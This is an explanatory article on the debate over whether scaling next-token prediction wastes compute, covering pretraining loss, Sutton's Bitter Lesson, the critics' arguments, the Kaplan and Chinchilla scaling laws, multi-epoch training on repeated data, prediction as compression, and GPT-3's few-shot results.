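# Scaling next-token prediction: the debate over whether it wastes compute

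## What does it mean to scale next-token prediction, and in what sense could it be a waste?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know by predicting what comes next in a stretch of text. This is called next-token prediction because the text is divided into tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Scaling it means using a larger model, more text and more computing power, or "compute". The leading AI laboratories have spent heavily on this since about 2020. The spending is based on the scaling hypothesis, the claim that known methods, given enough compute and data, will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something near it. AGI has no agreed definition, but it loosely means a system that can do whatever intellectual work people can. Critics call the spending a waste. Gary Marcus (2025), in *The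 most underreported and important story in AI right now*, estimated that about half a trillion dollars had already been invested on this hypothesis, which he thought unlikely to hold.

### How pretraining works

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of teaching a model to predict, starts from a network whose parameters have random values. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly the network's units act on one another, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview from the AI news site Transformer.

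A program first cuts the training text into tokens. At each position in a passage, the model uses only the preceding tokens to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program converts the probability the model gave to the actual next token into a penalty, called the loss. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely, and repeats the process on more text. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, describes the same process and the hope that the regularities a model learns this way will help it predict text it has never seen.

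The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities. If each word and the full stop in "Paris is in France." is one token, there are four predictions to score, because nothing precedes "Paris". The probabilities below are invented.

| Text so far | Token that came next | Weaker model's probability | Penalty | Stronger model's probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
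| Paris | is | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Paris is | in | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Paris is in | France | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Paris is in France | . | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Average (the loss) | | | 1.45 | | 1.08 |

The penalty is zero when the model gives a probability of 1 to the token that actually comes next, and it rises by 0.69 each time that probability halves. No model could bring the total to zero, because many different words can follow "Paris". In the row for "France", though, the gap between the two models comes from knowing some geography, and scaling is a bet that much of the remaining loss also comes from missing knowledge.

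Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy". Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, about 4.3 for the weaker model and 2.9 for the stronger one, so each model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among that many tokens. With logarithms to base 2, the sum of the penalties is the number of bits needed to store the sentence with the model's help (8.4 for the weaker model), so better prediction is also better compression. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that most other techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor, or compressor, on a very large body of text.

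Two models' losses are comparable only when measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz raises this objection to using loss to compare companies in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase. He adds that loss measures only pretraining.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In pretraining, it grows roughly as the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so ten times the parameters and ten times the text take about a hundred times the compute. Scaling laws are fitted formulas for predicting a model's loss from its size, amount of training data and compute.

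Pretraining produces a base model, which is trained only to continue text. All later training is called post-training. Some of it uses examples of good answers to teach the model to respond to requests. Some of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward can come from people's ratings or, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from a program that checks the answer to a coding or mathematics task. According to Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

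### The bitter lesson

Both sides of the debate appeal to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay Richard Sutton published in March 2019. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods using more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge, "and by a large margin".

Sutton gave four cases. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go programs followed the same course twenty years later, and also learned from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods that did far more calculation beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Deep learning later went further in the same direction. Computer vision replaced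 hand-designed features, such as edges and cylinders, with neural networks. In Sutton's account, researchers in each field built in what they knew, which helped for a while and then stopped helping, and the breakthrough came from search or learning on a larger scale. He did use the word "waste" in the essay, but he applied it to the time researchers spent making systems work the way they thought their own minds worked.

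Sutton argues in "The Bitter Lesson" that computation keeps getting cheaper, so the method that can use more of it eventually wins. This makes the essay less useful than its reputation suggests for deciding whether to buy a hundred times more compute this year, before the price falls.

It is also not obvious which side language models belong on. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that people had used the essay to justify scaling language models, the one method they had found for putting enormous compute into learning about the world. Sutton agreed that the models use massive computation, but said they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models one more example of the losing approach. Patel asked why a language model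 could not be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that in principle it could, but that in practice people who start from human knowledge get locked into it.

The disagreement is about whether human text counts as data from which a general method learns or as knowledge that researchers build in, like a chess programmer's rules. Sutton's 2019 essay supports both readings. He praised speech recognisers that learned from huge training sets of recorded human speech, but he ended by asking for agents that can discover, not agents "which contain what we have discovered".

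### Four charges under one word

Both camps also agree that the loss falls as compute rises, but they disagree about how much a lower loss matters. Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* (Dwarkesh Podcast, late 2023) presents the two positions as an invented dialogue. The Skeptic points out that models already beat people at next-token prediction and asks whether the scaling curves track any progress towards generality. The Believer concedes that the loss has almost nothing to do with the tasks anyone wants done, and finds it all the more striking that training on it works. The claim that scaling wastes compute takes four separate forms, and evidence that refutes one may not affect the others.

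The broadest criticism is that larger models gain no new kind of ability. François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library and then a researcher at Google, made this argument in a June 2024 interview with Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He said that a bigger model stores more patterns, which makes it more skilful and more useful, but that its intelligence does not rise "one bit". By intelligence he means the ability to master an unfamiliar problem quickly from very little data.

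Chollet's test is ARC, a set of puzzles made of small grids. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output, works out the rule and applies it to a new input. Average people scored about 85% by his account, and GPT-3 scored zero in 2020. He told Patel he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts on the spot to a task that is truly new relative to its training data.

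That condition is fair, but it is hard for outsiders to check because few people know what is in the training data. A high ARC score would not satisfy Chollet if the developers had trained the model on millions of similar puzzles. Patel replied with an example of the kind of evidence that would count against him. Google's Gemini 1.5 translated a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after reading its grammar book and dictionary in the prompt. A series of models that differ only in size would be better evidence if only the larger ones could do such tasks. If large and small models fail alike on unfamiliar tasks, Chollet is right.

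Some critics agree that scaling produces new abilities but think the returns shrink until the next increase in scale is not worth paying for. Marcus is the best-known proponent of this view. In *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste*, which followed a November 2025 interview with the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, he accepts that each bigger model "ekes out measurable improvements" but argues that the improvements are getting smaller while errors of fact, planning and generalisation persist. (The trillion is his own rough estimate.) In *The Second Worst $100B Investment in The History of AI?*, he suggests that a $100 billion model might do only slightly better on many tasks than one costing $10 billion or even $1 billion, that it would cost much more to run, and that few customers would pay the difference.

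"Returns" can mean lower loss, more ability or more revenue, and one can improve without the others. A small drop in loss could bring a large gain in what a model can do, or none. Marcus's view would be supported if successive tenfold increases in compute yielded smaller and smaller gains in ability, or ability that nobody pays for. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note from the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. This seems to count against a plateau, but it is a rate per year, and a claim about returns needs a rate per unit of compute. Raschka wanted the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis for that reason.

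Critics also argue, usually as part of a broader critique, that a developer could get the same ability with much less compute. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel includes inefficient use of compute among the faults he lists when summarizing Sutton's position. Chollet also thinks the approach that gets the most value per compute cycle lies between a language model's vast memory with shallow search and a small stock of hand-written operations with deep search.

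Chollet and Patel discussed the example of a 240-million-parameter model by Jack Cole, which Patel estimated was about a thousandth the size of the leading models of 2024. It scored 35% on ARC, the top score at the time. Cole had pretrained it on millions of generated ARC-like puzzles and trained it a little more on each test puzzle. Chollet said such models got only 1 or 2% without that last step. So a small model can do well on one narrow kind of task if someone prepares it for that task, but this doesn't show that it can match a large model across many kinds of tasks.

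*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) compares reasoning models (language models trained to work through many steps before answering) that have publicly downloadable weights and base models equally good at next-token prediction. Their scores on a combined index of benchmarks still rose over time, at 52% of the pace of the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Roughly half of the progress therefore did not need better next-token prediction. However, post-training also uses compute, and Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

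A training recipe that uses little compute would settle the debate if it matched a high-compute model on a wide range of tasks without depending on a high-compute model having been trained first. Even then, "waste" might be too strong a word. A laboratory that learns to train with a tenth of the compute can use the savings to train a better model, and nobody can be blamed for not using a method that did not yet exist.

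The last charge concerns what the money and the people would otherwise be doing. Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, by ending the open publication of leading research and by setting off a rush into language models, which he called an "off-ramp" from the path. Marcus expects projects on the $100 billion scale to delay AGI by drawing talent away from other approaches, and cites the linguist Emily Bender's complaint that language models have been "sucking the oxygen from the room". The critics do not agree on which route is being starved:

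- World models learn how an environment behaves, so as to predict what an action will cause. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is building them at AMI Labs.
- Learning from experience means trial and error with no human examples to imitate. Sutton favours it, as does David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence.
- Program search assembles a new small program for each new problem. Chollet expects the field to move that way, as The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports.
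- Neurosymbolic AI joins neural networks to explicit rules and symbols. Marcus has argued for it since before GPT-2, and Yuan Cao's Unreasonable Labs is one of the companies trying it.

This charge is the hardest to test, because it depends on what would have happened if the money had gone elsewhere. Chollet supports it by saying that progress was faster around 2015, when the field had a thousand times fewer people, but he gave no measure of progress. The rival approaches are also no longer short of money. Transformer reports that AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and World Labs, another world-model company, each raised about a billion dollars or more in 2026. Some of those investors might never have looked at AI without the success of language models. The charge would be much stronger if one of these approaches overtook language models with a fraction of their compute. It would be much weaker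 if they stayed behind despite proper funding, or if the ones that worked turned out to need a pretrained language model as a component.

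## How much does prediction improve with more compute?

Marcus's complaint that returns are shrinking and the complaint that the same ability could be reached with less compute both depend on how the loss changes as compute rises. Researchers have measured that relationship since 2020. It is so regular that a laboratory can fit a formula to many small training runs and forecast the loss of a very large one before starting it, as Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues explain in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026).

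### The power laws of 2020

The first widely used formulas came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss L followed a power law in each of three quantities, provided the other two were not holding the model back:

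L = (N₀/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters

L = (D₀/D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the training text

L = (C₀/C)^0.050, where C is the training compute, divided in the best way between N and D

N₀, D₀ and C₀ are fitted constants with no deeper meaning, since they depend on how a program cuts text into tokens. The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, and using ten times the compute cuts it by 11%. Each law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend over more than six orders of magnitude, though they noted that the loss must level off somewhere above zero. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss.

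They also gave the usual estimate of what training costs:

C ≈ 6ND

Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find how to adjust each parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six.

A developer with more compute therefore has to divide it between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of it should go into model size, with size N growing as C^0.73 and the amount of text D as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model about five and a half times as large on less than twice as much text.

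### Chinchilla's formula and the best split

DeepMind replaced these laws two years later. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that people now call the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

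- L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. Text is partly unpredictable, as with the word after "Paris".
- A/N^α is the loss that comes from the model being too small. A and α are fitted constants.
- B/D^β is the loss that comes from training on too little text. B and β are fitted constants.

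The last two terms add up to the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can lower. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The best split follows with a little calculus. A fixed budget C allows any N and D for which 6ND = C, so D = C/(6N), and the reducible loss becomes a function of N alone:

A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

The first term falls as the model grows. The second rises, because a larger model leaves compute for less text. At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that derivative by N and putting D back in gives

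αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, then, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as one per cent more text. Anywhere else, a developer could move compute from one to the other and get a lower loss for nothing. Solving for N and D:

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

When N and D grow in this way, both terms of the reducible loss shrink at the same rate, so their sum does too:

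reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

### What ten times the compute buys

With the published exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, since 10^−0.154 is about 0.70.

Those exponents were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication attempt from the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the data points by reading the colours off one of DeepMind's published charts. The published constants fitted these points badly. They also implied that the best ratio was about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20 and DeepMind's two other methods of estimation agreed with 20. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that the program that fitted the constants had stopped too early. The paper's own fit has α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658 and E = 1.8172, which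 brings the best ratio back to about 20. The combined exponent becomes 0.178, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 34%.

The table applies this refit, starting from Chinchilla's size and training text. Each row has ten times the compute of the row above.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Best number of parameters | Best number of tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
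| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10 | 230 billion | 4.3 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100 | 740 billion | 13 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 trillion | 41 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |

In a scaling law, "diminishing returns" means that each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, here a third. The absolute gains therefore shrink (0.053, then 0.035, then 0.023), while each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute under the refit and about 91 times under the published exponents.

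Marcus is right that each step brings a smaller improvement in terms of loss. But shrinking gains were part of the formulas from the start, so they don't show that scaling has broken down. It would have broken down if loss had stopped falling at the predicted rate. The formulas don't cover how much ability each cut in loss brings.

The floor, E, is the weakest part of the calculation, because it comes from extending a curve to infinity and nobody can observe it directly. The published fit and the refit give values for it that differ by 0.12, which is most of the 0.157 by which Chinchilla's loss could still fall. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for their own estimate. The 2020 laws have no floor, so they predict that ten times the compute will cut the total loss by 11%, while the refit predicts a cut of less than 3% at Chinchilla's scale. *From Approximation to Emergence*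 (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because different experimental conditions give different slopes. Better data and training methods also lower the loss, but the formula reflects them only through new values for its constants.

### Compute wasted in the literal sense

Between 2020 and 2022, the laboratories used their compute inefficiently by the standard of their own goal. Following Kaplan and colleagues and the example of GPT-3, they built larger and larger models but trained nearly all of them on about 300 billion tokens. The last column below gives an estimate, based on the refit, of the share of each model's compute needed to reach the same loss with the best split between model size and training tokens.

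| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Share of the compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | about 60% |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | about 50% |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | about a third |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | about 100% |

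These shares are rough, because the companies used different text and the formula fits worst for models with very few tokens per parameter. They still imply that between two fifths and two thirds of the compute was wasted. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on about 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as GPT-3 was.

They blamed how Kaplan's team had measured the loss. Most of the 2020 runs had the same length, 250,000 updates or about 130 billion tokens, and the same learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and it starts high and decays to zero by the end of the run so that the last updates make only fine adjustments. The team took the loss after, say, 10 billion tokens from partway through a long run, when the learning rate was still high. A run planned to end at 10 billion tokens would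 have finished its fine adjustments by then and reached a lower loss.

Short runs therefore looked worse than they were. At small compute budgets, this favoured small models trained for a long time. The penalty faded at larger budgets, where big models came out ahead, so the best model size seemed to grow much faster with compute than it does. Most of the 2020 models were also small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the curve bends slightly at larger scales.

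Part of the gap may also come from training small models with unsuitable settings, which would make size look more valuable than it is, whatever the schedule. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reconciled the two sets of results by shortening the warm-up, the opening stretch in which the learning rate climbs, and by matching the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text per update) to the model's size. These changes lowered the loss a lot for small models and very little for large ones.

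The new estimates put the best size for a model trained with Gopher's compute between 40 and 70 billion parameters. To test them, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. Its smaller size also makes it cheaper to run.

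The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser, the procedure that turns the loss into parameter updates, and a slightly different mix of text. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at that scale. But the gap was wide, and other laboratories have since confirmed that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate.

This is the best-documented case of the complaint that models could reach the same ability with less compute, but it did not count against scaling itself. The correction came from people trying to scale more efficiently, who kept the central finding of 2020, that more compute predictably lowers the loss, and changed only how to use that compute.

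### How the fits stand now

Nobody plans a large training run from either paper's constants any more. The rule of thumb they left behind, 20 tokens per parameter, applies more narrowly than people often assume. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, the ratio is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects millions of users may train a small model on far more text, because the extra training costs less than running a larger model for years.

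Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed the literature in *(Mis)Fitting* and found that studies disagree on the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, partly because they fit different equations and use different training set-ups and optimisers. Besiroglu and colleagues mention text quality as one source of variation, since a group training on higher-quality text found that fewer tokens per parameter were best.

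In *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, a June review on the machine-learning blog Lil'Log, Weng (2026) treats the basic pattern as one of the most important empirical findings in deep learning and the laws as tools for dividing compute between model size (N) and training data (D). A separate section covers how tricky the laws are to fit in practice. Weng places both the 2020 and 2022 laws in a "data-infinite" region, where fresh text never runs out, and deals with limited data separately. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the Chinchilla formula holds when the model sees each token once, the remaining reducible loss is already small, and the model is not overfitting.

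### When fresh text runs out

The first of those conditions is the hardest to keep meeting. In the table of tenfold steps, a thousand times Chinchilla's compute requires 41 trillion tokens, and compute is growing much faster than the supply of good text. The obvious remedy is to train on the same text more than once, with each full pass called an epoch.

Training repeatedly on the same text helps a model at first, but eventually the model starts to overfit, learning quirks of those passages as well as the patterns they share with other text. Its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on unseen text rises. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained small models on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text and found that the loss on unseen text was lowest after about 9 to 14 epochs. Larger models reached that point sooner.

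Lovelace and colleagues built this into the formula. An older approach had treated repeated text as a discounted form of new text, so that the first repeat is worth almost a full pass and later ones less and less, up to a ceiling. Under that approach extra passes can become useless, but they can never raise the loss. Lovelace and colleagues instead counted every repeated token at full value and added a separate penalty. With U for the number of different tokens, R for the number of epochs and P for a fitted constant, the simplest version is

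L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)N/U

With one epoch, the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla formula. The penalty grows with more epochs, and faster for a large model trained on little text. The formula was fitted to hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs.

Beyond a certain compute budget, it is better to train a larger model than to keep repeating the data. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 500 million tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 FLOP, training one model chosen by the Chinchilla formula and one chosen by their own. The Chinchilla formula's model had 700 million parameters, trained for ten epochs and reached a perplexity of 20.4. Theirs had 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three epochs and reached 17.7.

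They also found that strong weight decay reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, which makes it harder for a model to memorise particular passages. Their laws nevertheless kept it at one fixed strength for models of every size. In November 2026 the research group Q Labs presented a law without that restriction. As Vegesna, Baron and colleagues describe in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (2026), the best weight decay rises steeply with both the number of epochs and the size of the model. Their law has a fifth term:

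L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ − F/(N^ν U^ε R^ρ) × (1 − 1/M)^μ

The fourth term is again the overfitting penalty, with its own exponents. The fifth is the gain from averaging the predictions of M models, called an ensemble. This gain is zero with one model and rises towards a ceiling as M grows. F and the remaining Greek letters are fitted constants. Some members of the ensemble are copies saved at different points of a single training run, so they add no training compute, but running several copies for every prediction takes more compute than running one.

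With weight decay tuned in this way, the best model size, number of epochs and number of ensemble members all keep growing with compute, even when the text stays fixed. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best model for 5 trillion tokens would have at most 250 billion parameters, however much compute is available. Vegesna and colleagues estimate that with 10^29 FLOP, the best ensemble would have about 7,000 times as many parameters in total, or more than 300 per token.

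That comes close to the 2020 advice to build very large models and train them on a modest amount of text. The advice was wasteful then because there was plenty of unused text, and training a smaller model on more of it would have lowered the loss further for the same compute. With unlimited fresh text, the best use of 10^29 FLOP under the refitted Chinchilla formula would be to train a model with about 34 trillion parameters on 500 trillion tokens. A developer with only 5 trillion tokens has a hundredth of that text and has to use the compute in some other way.

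Averaging models is the more disputed part of the recipe. Yang and colleagues found that four models averaged together had a loss 0.16 lower than one model with twice the width, which took about the same compute to train. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) found that most ensembles still do worse than a single larger model trained with the same compute. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues reused 100 million tokens many times, so much of the error was overfitting that differed between models and that averaging could cancel. In the second comparison, each model had an amount of text suited to its size, which left less overfitting to cancel. Averaging cannot remove errors that all the models share because they learned from the same text. In the simplified mathematical model that Yang and colleagues analyse, the loss on a fixed dataset therefore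 approaches a limit that only more data can lower.

The Q Labs extrapolation goes far beyond the tested range. The group tested its rules for weight decay and learning rate at 16 times the compute used for fitting and came within 0.01 of the best loss. One of the datasets behind the fits had 50 million tokens, and 5 trillion is 100,000 times as many. A budget of 10^29 FLOP is about 170,000 times what Chinchilla used. Small errors in the fitted exponents become large over such distances. They led the early-stopped fit of 2022, which extrapolated much less far, to put the best ratio at 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20. The finding that larger models help on repeated text is better supported than the figure of 7,000.

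Some evidence for this comes from outside language. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026), also from Q Labs, applied one recipe for training on repeated data to molecules, DNA and crystal structures. A single training run matched standard models trained on up to 56 times as much unique data for molecules, and up to 24 times as much for DNA and crystals.

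## Why would better prediction bring other abilities?

Using a thousand times Chinchilla's compute would be hard to justify if it only lowered the loss slightly. Advocates of scaling argue that more useful abilities must improve too, because predicting text well amounts to compressing it, and compressing varied text well requires modeling whatever produced it. On this view, a model should eventually have to learn arithmetic, facts and reasoning to keep lowering its loss.

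### Turning a predictor into a compressor

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains arithmetic coding, the standard way to compress text using a model's predictions. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to the probability the model assigned it. It keeps only the share of the actual first token, divides that smaller interval in the same way for the next token, and continues to the end of the text. The compressed file is a binary number inside the last interval. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions, see which share the number falls into each time, and recover the text exactly.

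For "Paris is in France.", the weaker of the two invented models ends with an interval of width 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.003, and the stronger one with 0.0135. A wider interval takes fewer binary digits to specify, so the weaker model needs 10 bits and the stronger one 8. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that the length of the encoded text depends almost entirely on the quality of the predictions.

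Language models can compress data much better than standard compression programs. Greene compressed English news articles from 2026 with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which came out a year earlier. The common compression program gzip used 3.03 bits per byte, compared with 8 for uncompressed text. The Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters used 0.80, and the one with 14 billion used 0.60. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, compressed speech recordings to 16.4% of their original size, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a program designed for audio.

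These figures leave out the model, which the recipient also needs. The smallest Qwen3 model takes up 600 megabytes, while Greene's news sample was one megabyte. This matters because a program that stored the whole text could reproduce it from an almost empty file without having learned anything. Compression shows that a model has found regularities only if the model is small compared with the text.

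Greene describes a way to avoid this called prequential coding. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained model, and the sender encodes each batch of text before either of them trains on it. Both then train on that batch, which keeps their models identical, so the sender never has to send the weights. The total message length is the sum of the losses over the whole training run. A model cannot have memorised a passage it has not seen, so as long as the text doesn't repeat, a falling loss during pretraining reflects regularities that carry over to new text.

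### From compression to understanding

Theory gives a clean result for an ideal predictor. The Solomonoff predictor, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, combines the forecasts of every possible prediction program and gives a program of length ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^−ℓ. Delétang and colleagues state its guarantee, for any text x and any program q:

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

If a program of 10,000 bits captures the rules behind a text, the ideal predictor does at most 10,000 bits worse than that program in total, however long the text runs. Over a long enough text, it therefore predicts about as well as the true rules do. But the ideal predictor would have to run every possible program, which no computer can do. Pretraining instead adjusts the parameters of one network, and this result doesn't show that doing so finds the rules.

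The best-known argument that better prediction brings other abilities is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen argues that people's writing depends on logic, cause and effect, history and the behaviour of objects, so a model that predicts writing perfectly has to capture all of these. Branwen also describes what a model learns as its error falls, using rough figures in bits per character.

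| Bits per character | What the model has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every character is equally likely |
| 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces come |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, punctuation, plurals |
| Under 3 | Which words occur near each other, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Enough grammar for sentences to mean something |
| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns and genres; text that sounds human for a few sentences |
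| About 0.7 | What people achieve when they guess the next character |

The gains in prediction shrink as the things a model learns become more interesting. Branwen gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle ate some ice cream because "she" (or, wrongly, "he") likes sweet things. A model that understands pronouns saves one bit over a model that guesses between the two words. That is less than 0.02 bits per character over the 73-character sentence, though any reader would notice the error. Mistakes such as bringing a dead character back to life ten sentences later add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Branwen therefore claims that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that most of what people would call thinking lies in the small remaining gap between a good model and a person.

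Arithmetic shows why a model should eventually stop memorising. A table of every sum of two three-digit numbers has about a million entries, and each extra digit multiplies that by a hundred, while the procedure for adding stays the same. For a handful of examples the table is simpler, and Branwen expects a network to start by memorising. With enough varied examples the table becomes too large, and the simplest thing that still predicts the text "just is arithmetic".

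Branwen also asked how one could deny that a model understands everything if it predicted every string as well as a person does. A human-level average loss does not show that a model meets this condition. Greene measured Qwen3-14B, a small model by current standards, at 0.60 bits per byte on new English text, where a byte is nearly always one character. That is already below the human figure of 0.7, yet the model plainly does not match people at everything. The comparison is loose, because the human figure comes from guessing experiments on other text. But a model can reach a human-level average by predicting names, stock phrases and spelling better than people do, while still doing worse wherever the text takes reasoning.

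Branwen called the argument "logically impeccable" but said it had never seemed convincing, because it resembles a magic trick. The essay's reasons for doubt include that there might not be enough of the necessary text, or that a model might go on absorbing surface facts forever. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind.

### GPT-3 as a test of the argument

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was 117 times the size of GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) compared it with seven smaller models on tasks they had not been specially trained for. Each prompt contained up to about 100 solved examples of a task, followed by a new case to complete. The parameters stayed fixed, so the model had to work out the task from the prompt alone, which is called in-context learning.

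The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on two of these tasks. In the first, the model had to add two numbers below 100. In the second, it had to recover a word with random symbols inserted between its letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n".

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Removing inserted symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 2.2 |
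| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 27.3 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 67.2 |

All eight models had the same design and training objective, but only the larger ones could do these tasks reliably. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are as sudden as they look. GPT-3 also learned from the examples it was given in the symbol task. It recovered 8% of the words with only an instruction, 45% with one example, and 67% with a hundred.

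Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers to addition problems. They searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17, yet the model answered 80% of the 2,000 correctly. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was calculating rather than recalling answers.

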